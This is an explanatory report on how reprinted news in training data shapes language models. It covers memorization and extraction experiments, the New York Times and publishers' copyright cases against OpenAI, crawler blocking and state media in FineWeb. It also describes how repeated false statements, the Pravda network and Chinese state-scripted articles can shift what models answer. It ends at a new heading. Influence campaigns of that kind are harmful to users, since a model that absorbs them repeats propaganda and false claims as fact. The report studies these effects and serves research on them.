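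These results are weaker evidence against an effect of repetition than they may seem. Sequences that already score 0.95 can barely score higher. Any sequence whose score rises enough with repetition moves from the second group to the first, which hides the effect within each group.

Zhang and colleagues also measured redundancy, or how predictable the words in a text are. They classified about 79% of the memorized sequences as low in redundancy. This doesn't show that low redundancy causes memorization, because such text may be common among the other sequences too. When the researchers altered the start of a memorized sequence, its score fell by 0.6 on average, compared with 0.01 for other sequences. A model may therefore fail to reproduce a memorized story if the prompt uses a client's edited opening instead of the agency's.

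Models can also complete passages that never appeared word for word in their training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a list of dates and weekdays, a sequence of letters, and a dictionary site's standard text with a mushroom's name filled in. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with their own model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly, although none had appeared in that form during training.

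Some of these examples are easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues argue that others may come from near-duplicates that stayed in the training data, in which case the model did memorize the text, but from a slightly different copy. A model's exact completion of a news agency's story therefore doesn't show that the agency's own page was in its training data, since the edited versions on client sites could have been enough. This distinction can matter in lawsuits, where parties now frequently cite research on extraction.

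How a model trains on each copy also matters. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Fill-in-the-middle training moves a middle section of the document to the end, so the model learns to write it using the text on both sides. Developers have used this method for many coding models and for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model.

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same 103 billion tokens, one with each method. They added book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability of the next 32, counting a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%.

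Ordinary training made 3,279 of about 337,000 tested passages extractable, compared with 2,230 for fill-in-the-middle training. As the number of copies grew, extraction under ordinary training rose quickly and then leveled off, while extraction under fill-in-the-middle training rose roughly in a straight line and was slightly higher by 128 copies. von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that this happens because fill-in-the-middle training splits each copy at different points, so the model is trained on a different arrangement of the passage each time.

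### Inserted passages and real news copies

In all of these controlled experiments, the researchers inserted passages and chose the number of copies and the edits themselves, rather than using natural clusters of news stories. Lee and colleagues removed natural duplicates from web pages of all kinds, but didn't report separate results for news.

Real news copies differ from the altered passages in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. Metales and colleagues found that, among CC-News clusters with at least three articles, the median cluster had an average similarity of 0.95. Changing two separate words in a 404-word story has about the same effect. Most 75-word passages in such a story would still be exact copies, while an editor's cuts would remove others entirely. The opening might therefore have 40 exact copies and the last paragraph only 15. News copies overall are probably less alike, because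 these clusters leave out heavily edited versions that the detector missed.

Widely reprinted stories are usually about important events, so other reporters cover the same events and later articles repeat the names and quotations. A study that only compared stories with 2 copies and stories with 40 could not separate the effect of the copies from the effect of this other coverage, which is the same problem as with Nik Khah's famous lines. A better experiment would take real clusters of news articles, decide at random how many copies of each story to keep, and train a model on the result.

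## Have commercial chatbots reproduced articles because copies were widespread?

Commercial chatbots may have reproduced articles because copies were widespread, but no one has shown this publicly. In 2023, The New York Times alleged that OpenAI's models had reproduced its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the articles were old and that many other websites had copied them. The controlled experiments with repeated text make that explanation plausible, but testing it would require counts of each article's copies in OpenAI's training data, which neither side has published.

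### The complaint and OpenAI's explanation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint gave examples of what both sides call regurgitation, in which model outputs closely matched Times articles.

OpenAI (2024) responded on its website on January 8, calling memorization a rare failure that is more common when text appears more than once in the training data, for example because many public websites carry pieces of it. It wrote that the Times's examples seemed to come from years-old articles that had "proliferated on multiple third-party websites". OpenAI attached four links to that phrase but did not say how many copies of any article existed.

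In the statement, OpenAI also criticized the prompts, saying they often included long excerpts from the articles and that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2024, when it asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. On its running page about the lawsuit, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manufacturing "forced regurgitation".

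Duplicate copies may explain how a model learned an article, while the prompt affects whether the model reproduces it. A model given the first half of an article still has to produce the second half itself, which is why memorization researchers also use this method. Long excerpts and hand-picked examples make the results a poor guide to ordinary use, but they don't explain how a model could accurately continue an article at length without having memorized it.

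The New York Times opposed the motion in its *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (March 2024). In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims and kept others. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he found that the examples, together with reports of widely publicized cases, made it plausible that ChatGPT's users had infringed copyright. At that stage a judge only decides whether the allegations are plausible, so he didn't rule on why the models had produced the text.

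### How OpenAI counted 24 outputs in 20 million chats

Five groups of publishers are suing OpenAI together over more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation. OpenAI repeated the figure in an October 23 brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

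The passage that gives the count doesn't say how many words had to match, or whether the expert excluded articles that a user had pasted into the chat or that ChatGPT had just fetched from the web. The longest matches OpenAI cites are 29 and 43 words long, and only the second is longer than the 50 tokens that memorization researchers often require.

The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, according to OpenAI:

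| Whose expert searched | Share of conversations with regurgitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% |

The last figure would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so at least one expert must have searched a larger collection. OpenAI also mentions 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations. That total probably combines the 20 million with 88 million older ones, which a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over in March 2026. The older conversations predate OpenAI's filter for blocking regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Even if all 68 came from those conversations, the rate without the filter would be less than one in a million.

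But these rates depend heavily on what people ask ChatGPT, and few people ask it for old news articles. According to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025), the publishers' expert estimated in July 2025, before the publishers had the conversations, that 0.001% to 0.006% of them contained relevant material. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, and 24 would be 2% to 12% of those. The count therefore shows that users rarely receive memorized articles, but not how many articles the models have memorized or why.

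### Tests that tried to force the text out

Both sides' experts also prompted the models directly. These are the results as OpenAI summarizes them:

| Experts | Articles targeted | Scale | Text reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, with prompts about the articles | 710, chosen at random | Over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's, with adversarial prompts | 19, one from each outlet | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the content on average |
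| Those of The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Works of those publishers | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

OpenAI presents the last result as evidence that regurgitation is rare, but a small share of such a large archive can still be many articles. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 works. If the true share is close to 2.6%, the experts extracted parts of at least 150,000 works. That would be more than enough to check whether the extracted articles had more copies in the training data than the rest.

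The low share fits OpenAI's explanation. Two thirds of the Times works date from before 1981, and other websites have probably reprinted few of them. But many of the works may not have been in the training data. The publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works there, according to OpenAI's brief as reported by PPC Land. A model can't memorize an article it never trained on, so a fair test would have to leave those articles out.

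### The publishers' answer

In a motion of July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They had originally requested 120 million. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and continued deleting them after a May 2025 court order to preserve them. OpenAI also replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the sample, either because it had deleted the originals or because of a processing error. It first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the magistrate judge said made the data unusable. A later version had fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made searching harder.

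The publishers also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. That matters for their claims about browsing, but much less for memorization, because a chatbot can copy from a page it has just opened without having trained on it. The deleted conversations may have differed from the rest, but they would have to be very different to make regurgitation common, because the publishers' own experts found so little of it.

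The motion's other main allegation bears more directly on the question of copies. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarizes it as OpenAI hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently, so the publishers' experts had to search the data themselves on OpenAI's computers in San Francisco. In April 2026, OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. According to the News Plaintiffs, it included tools that searched the training data for their articles and sorted Times text by how likely a model was to regurgitate it. Much of the testimony is redacted.

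OpenAI told the court on August 14 that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). If the publishers are right, OpenAI could probably test its own explanation. It could use a tool that finds Times text in the training data to count the copies, then check whether the text it considered likely to be regurgitated had more copies.

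*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the court had not decided on summary judgment by November 2, 2026. OpenAI's page on the case still listed no decision later that month. A decision may reveal little about regurgitation. According to PPC Land, the publishers aren't seeking a ruling on OpenAI's outputs in their motion because they want the court to resolve the sanctions dispute first.

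### Where else repeated text could come from

Even if the articles in Exhibit J were repeated in the training data, the copies may not have come from other websites. OpenAI trained some of its models on Common Crawl and its own web collections, WebText and WebText2, so the same Times page could have entered through more than one of them. Common Crawl also revisits pages, which gives an article from 2012 more chances to be repeated than one from 2022. OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which holds more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI says it didn't fine-tune GPT-3 on that corpus.

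Two of OpenAI's other statements make copies on third-party sites a more likely source. In a brief for a parallel case about books, OpenAI (2026) says it deduplicates its training data. Since deduplication often misses edited reprints, the copies that remain may well be from other sites. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI also says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. A model trained entirely on data filtered this way could have learned the articles only from copies on other sites, but it isn't clear which models the blocklist covered.

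### Reprinted statements in open-weight models

Researchers can test memorization more directly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's output filter. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models on 200 books. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They then moved 10 characters forward and repeated the test until the end of the book.

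Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words of the first chapter, so extracting a text doesn't always require a long excerpt as a prompt. Memorization also varied widely between books, so an average across millions of articles is weak evidence about any particular article.

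Cooper and colleagues also extracted Facebook statements that were quoted in one book and widely reprinted elsewhere. The model may have learned these from the reprints rather than the book, as OpenAI suggests happened with the Times articles. But, as with the famous lines from novels, discussion and partial quotation could also explain the result.

The same problem affects news articles, which often quote press releases and speeches. If a chatbot reproduces such a quotation, it could have learned the words from any outlet that covered the event. The Times and the Daily News group removed quotations before they compared their articles with OpenAI's data, according to PPC Land. A test of whether chatbots reproduce articles because copies were widespread should also remove quotations from the chatbots' outputs.

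### What a real test would need

Reprints of the articles in Exhibit J support OpenAI's explanation only if a larger share of those articles have copies on other sites than of similar articles that the model can't reproduce. If 90% of the reproduced articles have copies, for example, that is strong evidence when only 10% of the comparison articles do, but no evidence when 90% of them do. The comparison articles should come from the same outlet and the same years, because older articles have had more time to spread.

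People outside OpenAI and Microsoft have only some of what such a test requires:

| What the test needs | The publishers' experts | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies of each article in the training data | Supervised access to the data, but no published counts | No access; public crawls give only a rough idea |
| Similar articles without reprints | Yes, from the publishers' archives, once they have counted the copies | Partly, for articles in public crawls |
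| A model without output filters | Probably, since they used non-public GPT models | Only open-weight models, not the ones in the lawsuit |

The publishers' experts are closest to having all three. The Times and the Daily News group already count an article as present in the training data only if a text there contains at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. The same rule would match most lightly edited reprints, so the experts could count the texts that match each article instead of only checking whether one does. But the publishers have little reason to count copies for their case, since a reprint on another site still contains their text.

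Independent researchers could run the whole test on OLMo 2, whose weights and training data are public. They could count the copies of each news article, match reprinted articles with similar unreprinted ones, and compare how easily the model continues them. That would show whether reprints make real news easier to extract, though not whether they explain why OpenAI's models reproduced articles.

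A simpler check would use the outputs in the complaint. Reprints often differ slightly from the original, for example in a changed word or a missing paragraph. If an output matches a reprint wherever the two versions differ, the model probably learned the article from that reprint or a copy of it. If it matches the Times's version, the source is less clear, because other sites may have copied the article exactly.

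## Which news sources gain weight from copying?

Copying gives extra weight to news agencies, newspaper chains and other publishers whose articles many sites reprint. But a source's share of a dataset can also grow because the crawler collects more pages from the source's own site, or because competing publishers block the crawler. Among English-language state media, outlets under government control now supply nearly all the pages in new crawls, and blocking probably explains the latest rise in their share better than copying does.

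### How copies add up

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over all the tokens it sees. A story on many pages supplies more of those tokens, so it counts for more in the average. If story i is nᵢ tokens long and the dataset holds cᵢ exact copies of it, its share of the average is

wᵢ = cᵢnᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ

where the sum covers every distinct text in the dataset.

Suppose a news agency publishes 10 stories and 40 clients reprint each one, which makes 410 pages including the agency's own. A local newspaper publishes 50 stories that nobody reprints. If all the articles are equally long, the agency's stories make up 89% of the text. Removing every duplicate leaves 10 agency stories and 50 local ones, which cuts the agency's share to 17%.

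Neither ratio is obviously right. Forty editors chose to print each agency story, which is some evidence that it matters to more people than a local council meeting does. But the 40 reprints add no reporting, while the local paper's stories cover 50 different events. One possible compromise is to weight each story by the square root of its number of pages, which would give a ratio of 64 to 50. Some developers also repeat documents according to how many duplicates they had.

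Real detectors miss some copies, so the result usually lies between the two extremes. If eight of the 40 client versions of each story escape detection, nine pages per story remain, and the agency still outweighs the local paper by 90 pages to 50.

When editors shorten an agency story, copying adds more weight to its opening than to its ending. If 40 clients each drop the last 30%, the dataset has 41 copies of the opening, including the agency's original, and one of the ending. A model then trains on the main facts far more often than on the background that agencies tend to put lower down.

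Copying also makes a story more likely to appear in the training data at least once. If a developer trains on a random tenth of these pages, each agency story has a 99% chance of being included, compared with 10% for each local story. The training data would include almost all of the agency's 10 stories but only about five of the local paper's 50.

A story's share of the average loss doesn't measure its influence on the finished model, because further copies change the model less once it predicts the story well. The share also can't show whether the model treats the story's claims as true.

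### Who gets the extra weight

Forty clients is an extreme case, since most clusters in the CC-News sample that Metales and colleagues studied included only two outlets. Publishers other than agencies also benefit, because syndication and sharing within newspaper groups together produced slightly more of the labelled matches than agency copy did.

Counting pages by website hides most of the weight a news agency gains from copying. If 40 clients each republish the same 10 agency stories, the agency's site has only 10 of the 410 pages with those stories, and each client's site has another 10. If a deduplication program then keeps one random page per story, as FineWeb's does, the agency's own page has a 1 in 41 chance of being kept. The agency's text would still have the weight of 10 stories, but nearly all of it would appear under other publishers' names.

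The rule for choosing which copy of an article to keep also affects how prominent each of a publisher's publications is in the data. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a training dataset built from 21.7 million articles by the Swedish publisher Bonnier News, whose publications often run one another's articles. Deduplication kept only the longest article in each group of near-duplicates and, together with quality filters, reduced the collection to 14.6 million articles. A publication that adds a paragraph to a shared article would therefore tend to have its version kept, even if another newsroom did the reporting.

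A source's rank also depends on whether pages or tokens are counted. The New York Times has more pages in C4 than any other site, but Elazar and colleagues found that Google's patent site has the most tokens. Token counts are the better guide to a source's weight in training because the loss is an average over tokens.

News agencies can also supply a large share of articles under their own names. In *Naver-News-KO* (2026), a dataset of 81 outlets from a Korean news portal, the agencies Yonhap, News1 and Newsis supply 25.6% of the articles. That figure excludes agency text that other outlets published under their own names, so the agencies' total share is probably higher.

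El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, counted CC-News articles by domain for the first half of 2023. The ten largest domains held 7.7% of the articles. Two of these domains, SportSpyder and NewsBreak, are aggregators and had 1.9 million articles together. Another two, the company and property sections of the French newspaper Le Figaro's site, also had 1.9 million together. The aggregators' pages probably consist largely of other outlets' work, while Le Figaro's are more likely to be its own listings.

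### Copies, extra pages and missing competitors

Three quite different events can produce the same skew. Suppose two publishers, A and B, start with 100 equally long articles each in a dataset:

| What changes | Pages with A's articles | Pages with B's articles | A's share | A's share after perfect deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sites reprint each of A's articles three times | 400 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
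| The crawler collects 300 more original articles from A | 400 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| B keeps the crawler away from 75 of its articles | 100 | 25 | 80% | 80% |

Deduplication restores the original balance only when copying caused the skew. It can't remove source A's new articles, because they are all different, and it can't add articles that the crawler never collected.

Copying can also reduce what is lost when a news source blocks the crawler. If the news agency in the earlier example blocks the crawler but its clients don't, 400 of the 410 pages still reach the archive, and all 10 stories remain after deduplication. If the local newspaper blocks the crawler, all 50 of its stories are lost.

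Other kinds of skew also survive deduplication. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from four pretraining datasets, including RefinedWeb and a deduplicated version of The Pile. Only about 5% of the documents had a clear political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four datasets, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. A separate count based on the leaning of news outlets also skewed left in the three datasets that record web domains. Copies that deduplication missed may contribute, but the skew is unlikely to come from reprints alone.

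### State media in FineWeb

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published an audit of state media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They matched web addresses with a database that rates state and public media by funding, ownership and editorial control. They combined the database's seven ratings into two groups. "Independent" outlets include public broadcasters such as the BBC, and "controlled" outlets include Russia's RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera.

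Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in the first crawl of 2013 to 93% in mid-2025. Two jumps account for most of the increase, and they seem to have different causes.

In 2016, controlled outlets' share of pages rose from 36% to 60% between two consecutive crawls about four weeks apart. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. The controlled outlets are unlikely to have published that much new material in a month, so Common Crawl probably began to collect more of their existing pages.

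In the second jump, the share rose from about 70% in late 2023 to 81% in early 2024, and then climbed to 93%. This time the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while that of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers opting out of web crawlers.

Their percentages allow a rough estimate of the page counts in the first and last crawls:

| Crawl | Pages from controlled outlets | Pages from independent outlets |
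|---|---|---|
| First of 2013 | About 300,000 | About 470,000 |
| Mid-2025 | About 350,000 | About 20,000 |

The controlled outlets' share rose so much mainly because the independent pages had almost disappeared, as controlled outlets had only slightly more pages at the end than at the start. Repeat visits to the same page can't explain the trend, since the audit calculates each share within a single crawl. It also assigns pages by web address, so it doesn't count a Xinhua story on an independent newspaper's site as a controlled page.

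The 93% is easy to misread, since state media of both kinds made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The audit also leaves out privately owned outlets unless the database rates them as captured by the state, and the omitted outlets dominate the press in countries such as the United States. Articles from controlled outlets aren't necessarily false.

The labels also date from 2025, but Li and colleagues applied them to every year. This matters most for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and accounts for more than 9 million of the 79 million English pages. Its label changed from independent to controlled in 2025. With labels from 2022, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on the agency's new label.

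State media matter more in languages with few web pages. The table gives their share of all FineWeb-2 pages in several languages:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
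| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The remaining state-media pages in Uyghur and Turkmen come from unrated outlets, not independent ones. Uyghur has only about 30,000 state-media pages, compared with roughly 7 million in Russian, but they make up a far larger share because there is so little other Uyghur text. A large share for state media doesn't necessarily mean government control, since public broadcasters supply those pages in Norwegian and Māori. Li and colleagues didn't train models on any of this material, though a separate study of Chinese state media did.

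### Which publishers block the crawler

Li and colleagues inferred the effect of blocking from falling page counts. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) measured blocking directly by studying robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. Their sample contained 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the media-rating organization Media Bias/Fact Check.

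The share of reputable sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 33% by January 2024 and 48% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 1.0% to 3.1%. The steepest increase among reputable sites came just before the second jump in the state-media audit. This timing supports Li and colleagues' explanation, although neither study checked whether the outlets that disappeared from FineWeb were the ones that had blocked the crawler.

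Blocking on this scale could change the mix of sources considerably. Suppose a crawl has 90 pages from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites. If both groups withdraw pages at the May 2025 rates, about 47 reputable pages and 10 misinformation pages remain. The misinformation share rises from 10% to 17% without any new publishing or copying.

The real effect may be smaller or larger. Large sites may be more likely to block than small ones, and some crawlers ignore robots.txt. Websites can also refuse a crawler's requests outright, and the two groups were much more alike in how often they did this. About a quarter of each refused requests that appeared to come from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't run that test for Common Crawl's crawler.

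Blocking the crawler doesn't remove the articles that earlier crawls collected. PPC Land lists The Economist, the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times among the publications with articles in the archive. Some of these articles were behind paywalls, but the crawler can save their full text because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription. A dataset that combines many years of snapshots will therefore be less skewed by blocking than one made only from recent crawls. Its news from reputable outlets will also tend to be older.

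### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that repost material from Telegram channels and Russian state media, especially the agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. It publishes no original work. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counted 15.0 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages by October 28, 2026. The network was adding about 18,000 articles a day.

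Far fewer of these articles have reached Common Crawl. For *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched the archive for page addresses from the sitemap of the network's English-language site. They found 37 articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site had 2.4 million articles by October 2026, so the crawler has probably missed most of them. A single crawl holds about 2.1 billion pages, according to Common Crawl, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would be about one page in 50,000.

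DFRLab concludes that the material will almost certainly skew future models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the counts alone don't establish this. The network's share could be much larger on a narrow topic with little other coverage, but the audit doesn't measure shares by topic. It also covers the raw archive, which developers filter and deduplicate before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes removing the network's domains along with others under EU sanctions.

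DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had memorized Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the December 2023 training cutoff of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B. It instead prompted the model with the opening sentences of older propaganda articles, with mixed results:

- The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
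- DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.
- The archived pages that DFRLab checked from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, contained no article text, because the sites load it with JavaScript and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript.

The RT result fits the idea that repeated pages are easier to extract, but it comes from one article, and DFRLab doesn't compare it with similar articles that the crawler archived only once. The failure with Reliable Russian News doesn't prove that Meta filtered out the site, since models often can't reproduce pages they trained on.

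Deduplication would probably remove only some of the network's pages. A detector could match an English TASS story with its Pravda copy and keep either one, but it would miss translations. Posts from Telegram may have no other copy in a web crawl, and the Pravda page would then count as unique and stay. Blocking the network's domains removes all of these pages but leaves copies of their text on other sites.

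## Do models believe a claim more when it has been reprinted?

Reprints in a prompt make some models much more likely to accept a false claim. phi4 accepted 21% of invented claims when the prompt contained one copy of a report and 90% when it contained three. The evidence about copies in training data is weaker. Repeated false statements can displace facts a model has learned, but no one has trained models on the same news stories with different numbers of reprints and compared which claims they accepted.

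"Believe" here means only that a model answers as if a claim were true, or gives it a higher probability than the alternative. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this for a question x as

ΔLL = log p(true answer | x) − log p(false answer | x)

A positive value means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Suppose a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.1 as the name of the rubber object hockey players hit. The difference is log 6, or about 1.8. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the difference falls to −0.7 because the false answer is now more probable.

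### Repeated false statements in training

Churina and colleagues studied continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model on new text to bring it up to date. They chose 52 facts and paired each with a plausible false alternative. They then prepared many texts stating one version or the other, in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts, social media and academic writing. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters trained on mixtures of these texts:

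| Share of texts with the false version | Share of answers with the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives more than 55% for the 50% mixture as well, which conflicts with these detailed results.

Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, and that share changed little between mixtures, so false answers mostly replaced true ones. Often a model gave the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switched to the false one within a short period.

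It's hard to apply these results to news reprints. The texts were reworded versions of a claim rather than copies, and the models trained on nothing else. Each model trained on four texts per step for 12,000 steps, or about 900 texts per fact. Heavy training on so little material also damaged the models. When asked late in training to justify a false answer, they often produced loops and fragments. Some of the "false" texts were also arguably true, such as the news-style text about hockey, which describes a street hockey tournament played with a rubber ball.

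The 50% mixture suggests that the balance between true and false text matters, as well as the amount of repetition. Even with equal numbers of each, the false version appeared in only about 30% of answers. Reprinting could upset that balance in real news. If 40 newspapers print an agency's mistaken report and five print the correction, 89% of those pages contain the mistake. It is unknown whether this would change a model's answer when the 45 pages are scattered among billions of others.

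Metales and colleagues tested the effect of reprinting more directly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a simulated 30-day stream of one-sentence reports, in which each lie had an original and ten word-for-word copies. A model that trained on every report absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people. A model that trained only on the first report of each claim absorbed 83%, and the difference could be due to chance.

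Extra copies therefore added little once the model had learned a claim. But both models were also trained repeatedly on a stored sample of earlier claims, so even the second model could be trained on the same claim many times. Large pretraining runs are different. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy of a passage had almost no detectable effect on the model, while the effect of 64 copies was easy to detect. Reprints may well determine whether a large model learns a little-known claim at all.

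### Chinese state media in training data

China's government sometimes sends newspapers a script to print, much as a news agency supplies wire copy. For *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then looked for text that overlapped with these articles in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl.

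The researchers measured overlap by the cosine similarity of five-word shingles. If no shingle occurs twice within a text, this is

cos(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

Documents counted as a match if their score was at least 0.2, which is a loose threshold. Two 404-word articles would reach it by sharing a single 84-word passage. Their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.11, so FineWeb's deduplication would almost certainly keep both.

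About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched a state-coordinated article. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Most of the matches probably involve copying. Two assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying from each other or from a common source.

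Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news domains. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Blocking government and news domains would therefore leave most of this text in the dataset, although the list of known domains was probably incomplete.

Not all of the 3.1 million documents are reprints, however. Most share only passages with the state articles, and Waight and colleagues think that more of the matches come from the spread of standard official phrases than from crawled newspapers that had to print the scripts. Someone writing independently about a different event could use the same phrases.

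To test whether commercial models had trained on similar text, the researchers collected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and accepted completions with small differences. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, rates at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

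The researchers also tested longer passages, taking three consecutive sentences from each of 6,499 articles based on scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models together completed 37 different passages. Several were condolence messages from Xi, which follow a standard form and are easier to guess. The researchers didn't test scripts that only a few newspapers had printed, so the result can't show whether wide reprinting made the passages easier to extract.

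### What the scripted articles did to Llama 2

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese text, on three separate collections. The first contained scripted news, the second other state-controlled news with similar topics, dates and lengths, and the third ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on each collection, they taught the model to follow instructions in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favorable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the extra Chinese text.

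After only 6,400 scripted articles, the newly trained model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made answers more favorable, but by less. After 64,000 examples, the researchers asked each model whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy, and the one trained on ordinary web pages that it is an autocratic state.

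The comparison between scripted and unscripted news shows that the effect isn't simply due to training on Chinese text, or on coverage of the same events in state-controlled newspapers. But it can't separate the effect of the scripts' content from the effect of repetition. The scripted articles included many versions of the same texts. For example, the 6,499 widely printed articles came from only 1,788 clusters. If the unscripted articles repeated each other less, repetition could explain some of the difference between the two models.

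The articles also came at the end of training, when new text tends to have the most influence. To test repetition alone, researchers could train one model on a set of scripts once and another on the same scripts ten times, adding neutral text to keep the total length equal. If the two models gave equally favorable answers, the content of the scripts would explain most of the effect.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this influence. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after all the answers had been translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language also tended to be more favorable to its government where the press was less free. Repetition is one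 possible cause, but censorship of critical text could produce the same pattern even if no articles were reprinted.

### Copies in the prompt

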